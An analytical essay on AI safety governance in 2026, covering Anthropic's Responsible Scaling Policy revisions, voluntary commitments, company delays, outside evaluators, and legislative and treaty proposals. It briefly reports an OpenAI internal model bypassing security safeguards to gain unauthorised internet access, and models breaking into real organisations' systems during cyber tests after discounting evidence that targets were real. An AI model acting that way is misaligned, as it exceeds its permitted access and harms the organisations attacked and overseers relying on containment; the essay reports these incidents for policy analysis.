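In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. In these frameworks, developers publish which safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

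Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, but the company put it in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. In the policy's second version, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

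Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions. These were the main ones:

| Version | Main change | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test models every six months instead of every three | Avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that the next security standard must stop | Described it as a minor revision |
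| 3.0, February 2026 | Drop the promise to pause; add published safety goals and risk reports | One company can't meet the highest standards alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | State explicitly that it may still choose to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the log |
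| 3.3, May 2026 | Revise the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Track the danger more closely |

The early changes to Anthropic's policy were small, but they loosened its requirements as those became harder to meet. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests after finishing one round three days late. It narrowed the security standard in the same month the company first had to meet that standard.

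The policy still affected what Anthropic did. To meet the new standard, the company built filters that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has used them on the relevant models since May 2025.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, and said the thresholds had been much harder to judge than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

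Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once the dangers became clearer. It wrote that they had instead prioritized competitiveness and growth. It doubted that it could meet its own strictest standards without their help, and cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The underlying argument was that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful competitors could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger an expensive pause. This is close to the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, because a promise that was attractive in 2023, when the thresholds were far away, became unattractive to keep once they were near.

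Anthropic's models were very close to some of its policy's thresholds when the company rewrote it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to be sure that its models couldn't do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, if a model could do that work, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. In Anthropic's defence, it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model without waiting to cross the threshold.

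The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep its existing protections and try to match any competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals on which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only its own staff can use.

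### What critics made of the change

Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model that posed unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and publishing a report that the risk is too high while still releasing the model won't have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

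They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. They also thought it should have pressed harder for regulation if competition was the obstacle. The company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

They nevertheless came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it also means the original promise was worth much less than it seemed.

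Anthropic has met some of the new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company completed one almost three months early, which was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. The same month, it added a goal to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

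On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. Under version 2.2 of its policy, meeting a very similar threshold would have required Anthropic to have security good enough to stop theft by foreign governments, pause, or invoke its exception. The current policy requires it to pursue its Roadmap goals on security, alignment (making models behave as intended) and record-keeping. Anthropic recommends stricter measures to the industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

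The rewrite therefore reduced what Anthropic had to do when it declared the threshold met less than nine months later. But the company might not have declared this based on a forecast under the old policy, when doing so could have led to a pause.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and reporting what models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these commitments.

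The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

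A company with a low score may have acted on its commitments without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the companies also hardly develop models of their own. A high score doesn't show that the commitments had an effect, because a company might have done the same things without promising anything.

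The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher, perhaps because the most committed ones signed first. The White House had created no way to monitor progress, so nobody could say with confidence which promises had changed a company's behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success and require companies to publish evidence of it.

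### Delays that companies chose

Two companies accepted delays in 2026 that no law required. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests.

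OpenAI released a better successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited only a little longer. The decision to withhold the earlier model is still good evidence that a company's internal standard can stop a nearly finished product. OpenAI had not always been so careful. Its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report described in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

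On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision.

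Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that improve its models' abilities to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

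Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they thought this was slightly too low. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that Anthropic is not stopping its other research and development during the delay. The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic maintains it, the forecasters expect it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These figures come from modeling a process nobody has yet observed, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty in similar estimates.

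Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the forecasters are right, the delay will set Anthropic's technical progress back by far less than six weeks. The company may still lose sales if its next model comes out later. The main benefit will depend on how Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks might be enough to fix a known security weakness, but probably not to solve a research problem that people have worked on for years.

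Oddly, Anthropic delayed training in November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical reply, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. An outsider couldn't have predicted the delay from the written policy, which doesn't oblige the company to do the same next time.

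### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, who also work inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

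METR had already shown why access matters when it reviewed an August report in which Anthropic said that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR read the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR thought the company might have crossed its threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

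But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models. The November declaration is based partly on what Anthropic expects from those models, so the public can't check it. Anthropic said it had removed information that might help its competitors.

New Mexico's own group of reviewers at the Carlsbad waste plant closed when its federal funding ended, and AI evaluators such as METR are in a similar position. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and federal law doesn't require Anthropic to continue it.

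### What governments withdrew and what they kept

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It used a Cold War law on industrial production to make developers tell the government when they were training very large models and share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, and his administration described such policies as barriers to American innovation.

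The order was binding but lasted less than 15 months. The voluntary commitments that companies had made to the same White House remained in place, as Wang and colleagues note, but nobody could enforce them. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way.

American states have had more success. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

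Under California's SB 53, a company can weaken its framework, but it has to publish and justify the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November 2026.

Opponents of state AI laws have repeatedly tried to override them at the federal level. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt stalled that December, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House and its allies in Congress tried again in June 2026. According to Lotz, states were still leading on regulation at the end of November.

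Europe has kept its AI Act, passed in 2024, but postponed a large part of it. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved them to December 2, 2027. Similar duties for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Officials said companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. Those are reasonable grounds for delay, and the new dates are fixed, but companies that had prepared on time may take the next deadline less seriously. The postponement didn't cover the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

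The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and calls for restrictions on AI are growing in Washington. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. By early December, the elections had not changed any federal AI law. Whether they will is uncertain, since winning candidates often don't pass everything they promised.

The four outcomes for these commitments are mostly poor:

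| Outcome | Anthropic's promise to pause | 2023 White House commitments | 2023 executive order | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision taken | Yes, in 2023 | Yes, by 16 companies | Yes | Yes, in 2024 |
| Kept in force | No; dropped in February 2026 | On paper | No; revoked in January 2025 | Yes, but postponed |
| Carried out | Partly; added safeguards in 2025 | Partly; average score of 53% | Partly | Not yet |
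| Hazard reduced | No agreed measure | No agreed measure | No agreed measure | No agreed measure |

### Money and control

Competition clearly contributed to the February rewrite, because Anthropic gave it as a reason. Stock market investors can't have caused it, since the company's shares didn't start trading until November 19. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from private investors earlier in February, but no published evidence shows that those investors asked for the change.

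The stock market listing made Anthropic disclose more. In its first public filing, on October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later, it added in an amendment that this had already happened. In another amendment, it announced that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. Companies that mislead investors can face expensive lawsuits, so managers have a stronger reason to be candid in a securities filing than in a voluntary safety report.

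Public shareholders also have little power to make Anthropic hurry. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, according to an October article in Fortune. But the same people were in charge when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Their control protects safety decisions from outside investors, but not from the founders' own judgement that they have to keep up. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which nobody knows yet because Anthropic has been public for only two weeks.

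OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company, by contrast, would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the time it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. A private company doesn't have to publish quarterly earnings reports, but its investors still expect a return, and the public learns less about what those investors are told.

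AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about debt, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. Two weeks later Anthropic still raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

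On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%. Other news might have moved the price, so one day's rise can't show that investors liked the decision, but it counts against the idea that share prices always fall when companies act cautiously.

Falling prices could weaken safety commitments, because a company that is short of money may rush its next product. They could also help, because every developer might have less money for training and feel less pressure to race. Neither effect has a documented example from this autumn. Anthropic may have found a delay easier to afford with $81 billion in the bank, though Amodei didn't give that as a reason.

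### Did the incidents of 2026 lead to binding rules?

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. Testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

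The incidents fit the definition of a focusing event fairly well, because they were sudden and visible and made an old worry concrete. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and other rivals supported the idea. But pressure for a slowdown had started earlier. By July 28, two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter on pacing development.

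On September 29, Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu describes it as Washington's response to the run of safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord "a start".

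Like the 2023 commitments, the accord depends on companies policing themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI carried out part of it within weeks by letting evaluators in that autumn. Anthropic had promised to do so before the signing, so this progress can't be credited entirely to the accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for federal legislation that includes a requirement for every frontier developer to let evaluators in.

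By December 5, four months after the first disclosures, the incidents had led to no new federal law. It is too soon to say they failed as focusing events, because governments took 28 months to get from the report of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone negotiators and the EPA were already working to deadlines, and Congress has none for AI. The nearest test is Anthropic's statement that it will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

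## Which lessons apply to AI and which do not

AI resembles CFCs in having few producers and nuclear waste in having no substitute, but it changes much faster than either. The differences affect how easily a government can commit itself to a safety rule:

| Feature | Older hazards | Frontier AI | Effect on commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | About 15 companies made CFCs | A handful of leading developers | Easier, while training stays expensive |
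| Substitute | Available or within reach for CFCs and PCBs | No equally capable model that is reliably safe | Harder |
| Who bears the cost of delay | Mostly taxpayers and later generations | Partly people alive now, including developers | Slightly easier |
| Ease of measurement | Instruments can measure CFCs in the air | Regulators can count computing power but not danger | Harder |
| Rivalry between states | Mostly commercial | Commercial and military | Much harder |
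| Speed of change | Decades | Months | Harder |
| Reversibility of the harm | Slow or impossible | Impossible once a dangerous model is public | Easier for temporary limits, harder for late ones |

Having few producers helps less if one of them publishes a powerful model for anyone to download. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries that cyber defenders could still be struggling with Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, when a downloadable equivalent appears.

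Chemical companies looked hard for CFC substitutes once they expected regulation, and AI developers might likewise work harder on safety if they couldn't use unsafe models. But chemists in 1987 already knew which molecules might work. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align an AI far more capable than people.

Regulators can count the computation used to train a model, much as they counted tonnes of CFCs. But a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whenever it is made, while developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computation. Tests of what a model can do are hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably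 safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

Unusually for a long-term hazard, AI's producers are worried about delay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs in 1986 helped produce a treaty within about a year, but members of Congress lose little by waiting to act on AI.

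Ozone treaty members review their limits at least every four years, but an AI developer can replace its best model several times a year, so the same review schedule may be too slow for AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

A temporary limit on training needs less evidence than a permanent ban, as in the earlier option-value example. Publishing a model cannot be undone, so it should have to meet a stricter test.

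### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei's November essay outlined a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would also examine it, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. A waiting period would delay the use of a much stronger model to build the next one. An agency could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, Parekh (2026) calls this close to a licence to train.

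Mandatory testing resembles the certification of the New Mexico waste plant, which the EPA must renew every five years. Such testing requires testers who don't depend on the company's goodwill. An earlier Anthropic framework would have rated evaluators and assigned them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. Without a rule like that, developers could get evaluators to soften their findings, as Monsanto did with a firm that tested PCBs.

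An agency would also need to know what a test result means. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds, and regulators using similar thresholds would have the same trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an OpenAI blueprint for listing duties without stating their prerequisites. Europe similarly had to postpone its high-risk AI rules because the technical standards weren't ready.

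Embedded evaluators would work much like bank examiners, who have desks inside the banks they supervise. A legal right of access would protect them if a company withdrew its permission, but they would also need secure funding, which New Mexico's reviewers at the waste plant lacked. Evaluators might also grow too friendly with the staff they sit beside.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. Like the pause in gene-splicing research in the 1970s, it would delay work that can easily resume. In Lifland's forecasts, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

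A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the rule applies to models that are at least 20% better on some agreed scale, and each new model is 5% better than the one before. If regulators compare each model with the previous one, none has to wait. If they compare it with the last model that completed a wait, every fourth model has to wait, because 1.05^4 is about 1.22.

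Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. According to Parekh, he now prefers blocking models that lack safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the computing limit. Leicht thinks such limits are easy to measure but fairly easy to game, and recommends combining them with safety standards and speed limits. The ozone treaty suggests starting with something measurable, but measuring computing power won't help much if companies can relabel research as product work.

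### A treaty with a compute threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Government safety institutes would test these models during development, and member states would have to pause any that an institute judged unacceptably risky. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. The plan combines a limit on a measurable quantity, as in the ozone treaty, with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

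It would need both the United States and China as members. China had no single official safety institute when the proposal appeared, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Some of the hardware for tracking chips needs more research, and countries might have to replace or refit chips already in use.

The choice of threshold is contentious. Regulators count floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP for its strictest category of general-purpose models, and Biden's executive order used 10^26. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25, a ten-thousand-fold range.

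Any fixed computation threshold will become outdated. If developers can reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year, a model that once needed 10^25 FLOP will need about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years and will fall outside the treaty. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has the opposite complaint about a bill that Anthropic drafted, saying its 10^25 threshold would eventually catch startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both problems could occur together, because cheaper chips would let more companies reach the threshold while better methods let dangerous models stay below it.

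The ozone treaty's adjustments offer a partial solution, since they bind members without new ratifications. But they take effect six months after notice, and some researchers want AI thresholds revised every couple of months. Members of an AI treaty could agree in advance to let their safety institutes change the thresholds, though governments may be reluctant to give technical bodies so much power.

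A treaty could also fail because one side thinks it is designed to keep the other ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one study covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works. The same study argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from stopping others. China might view a limit on AI that takes effect while American companies are ahead much as the Soviet Union viewed the Baruch Plan.

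### Restrictions on countries that stay out

Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an international organisation that would certify countries for meeting common AI safety standards. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz reviews, would instead restrict essential inputs such as advanced chips.

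Both borrow from the ozone treaty's trade limits, which could bring in the remaining countries once the largest markets had joined. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, many countries would prefer to keep trading with that country.

Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator for CFCs, but someone in an uncertified country can use an AI model over the internet or download one. Chips are a better target for trade controls because they are physical and come from few suppliers.

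Rewarding countries for complying is the harder problem. A country outside the ozone treaty could escape its trade restrictions by showing that it met the targets. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while coordinating with China on safety. If China can't regain access to chips by meeting a safety standard, the restrictions give it no reason to meet one. Sharing AI's benefits could be a separate reward, like the ozone fund. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. Smaller forms of cooperation don't need a bargain over chips. In September 2026, for example, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

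### Liability and compulsory insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor owners to insure against accidents. Each nuclear power station carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for frontier AI, in which victims of a catastrophe wouldn't have to prove that the developer had been careless.

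Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for a risk before the harm occurs. Liability did little to restrain 3M in the 1970s because the company would not have to pay for decades. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, a fair premium is $200 million a year, starting now. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect their customers, and a second layer of coverage, shared among companies, would give them a reason to watch one another.

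Insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes, however, so they could set premiums much too low or refuse cover. A shared pool would also be harder to fill in a small industry. More than 90 reactors support the nuclear pool, but five AI developers would owe $3.2 billion each to provide $16 billion. If the possible damage is far larger than that, the limit on liability becomes a subsidy. Insurance can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so it can only supplement rules that prevent harm.

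Amodei would keep existing liability law, under which a company pays if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Keeping the present rules is politically easier than requiring insurance, but victims would have to prove fault using evidence that the developer holds, as Tennant had to when he sued DuPont.

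### The case against early rules

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies are shaping regulation to suit themselves. He argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses making small custom models can't. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and half of revenue for a company with $100 million.

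Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to an earlier post by Parekh. That limit answers much of Sacks's objection, but it doesn't address smaller models that people can download and alter, which VandeHei and Allen note also worry safety advocates.

A rule can be good even if a company profits from it. DuPont stood to gain from replacing CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering. But it is sensible to let someone other than the company write the details. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks would leave safety to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and House Speaker Mike Johnson took the same position in September (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The record of voluntary commitments is too poor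 to rely on developers alone.

Rules that Congress writes early could preserve a mistake, as the 1987 amendment on Yucca Mountain did. Leicht replies that waiting could lead to something worse. If politicians become frightened before anyone has designed a good mechanism, he expects them to shut down a laboratory or ban new models. A bill to ban superintelligence is already in Congress. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) criticizes it as one of the most radical measures ever proposed there.

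Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Their argument is strong for jobs and productivity, because a hospital can't reorganise itself every time a new model appears. It is weaker for cyberattacks, since the models that broke into companies' systems in 2026 didn't need those companies to adopt them first. Pacing AI development could also improve resilience by giving defenders more time.

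Another objection is that a slowdown would help China. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Parekh. If the 60-to-90-day wait delays automated AI research by two months, as Lifland forecasts, it would use up a sixth to a third of that lead, assuming China doesn't slow down too. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and wants tighter controls on chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and would therefore pause soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers could probably stay ahead through a short wait without China's agreement, but not through a slowdown lasting years.

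Critics of nuclear analogies point out that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect, and is largely privately owned. Hatz replies that comparing different technologies can still be useful because it can show which policies won't transfer. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy nuclear institutions. Most of these criticisms are about comparisons with nuclear weapons. Civilian nuclear power is closer to AI because private companies run it for profit under government supervision. The evidence from nuclear waste that applies best to AI is about vetoes, budgets and broken promises, because it doesn't depend on the physics.

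### A rule that has to survive 2028 and 2029

Suppose Congress enacts a 90-day waiting period in 2027, investment in AI falls by half in 2028, and a president who campaigned against the rule takes office in January 2029. Passing the law is already a large assumption. Senate Democrats are preparing AI legislation, according to Parekh, but it will need President Trump's signature unless two thirds of each house vote to override a veto.

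The rule has to be a law, since an executive order would be as easy to revoke as Biden's was. It should also leave state laws in place, as Amodei recommends. If the federal rule has an 80% chance of surviving the slump and then an 80% chance of surviving the new administration, its chance of surviving both is 64%. If California has a similar rule with an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one rule survives is 82%. The real figure would be lower, since an administration hostile to one would probably attack the other.

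The law also has to work when officials do nothing. If developers can use a new model for research after 90 days whether or not anyone has examined it, the administration can make the rule ineffective by leaving posts empty. If developers also needed an independent evaluator's report, empty posts would delay them, and they would press the administration to fill the posts. Swedish reactor owners produced a disposal plan under similar pressure. To reduce the risk that AI companies press for repeal instead, the evaluators need enough money to finish on time.

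Suppose an agency's oversight work costs $200 million a year, and developers pay a 0.1% levy on their computing spending. If they spend $300 billion in a normal year, the levy raises $300 million, which leaves $100 million for a reserve. If spending halves, the levy raises $150 million, which is $50 million short, so the surplus from one normal year covers two bad ones. The agency must be able to spend the reserve without an annual vote, or the money could sit unused like the American nuclear waste fund.

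Companies will ask for exemptions in a slump. The waiting period is easier to defend than a ban on releases, because a developer can sell its new model while it waits and only has to hold off on using it to build a better one. Any exemption should expire unless the company justifies it again. American farmers' exemptions for methyl bromide eventually fell to zero this way.

A developer could also go bankrupt while holding dangerous model weights. Governments collect money for nuclear waste disposal while reactors are still earning revenue, and they could make AI developers pay a deposit, while they can still afford it, to cover the cost of guarding or destroying the weights. The law should name an organisation to take custody of the weights, because a bankruptcy court might otherwise sell them to the highest bidder.

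Companies that have already paid to comply may defend the rule if repeal would help less careful rivals. They are less likely to defend it if Chinese developers have caught up by 2029. If the president and both houses of Congress want to repeal the rule, they can. Good drafting can at most force them to hold a public vote, with the evaluators' latest reports already published.
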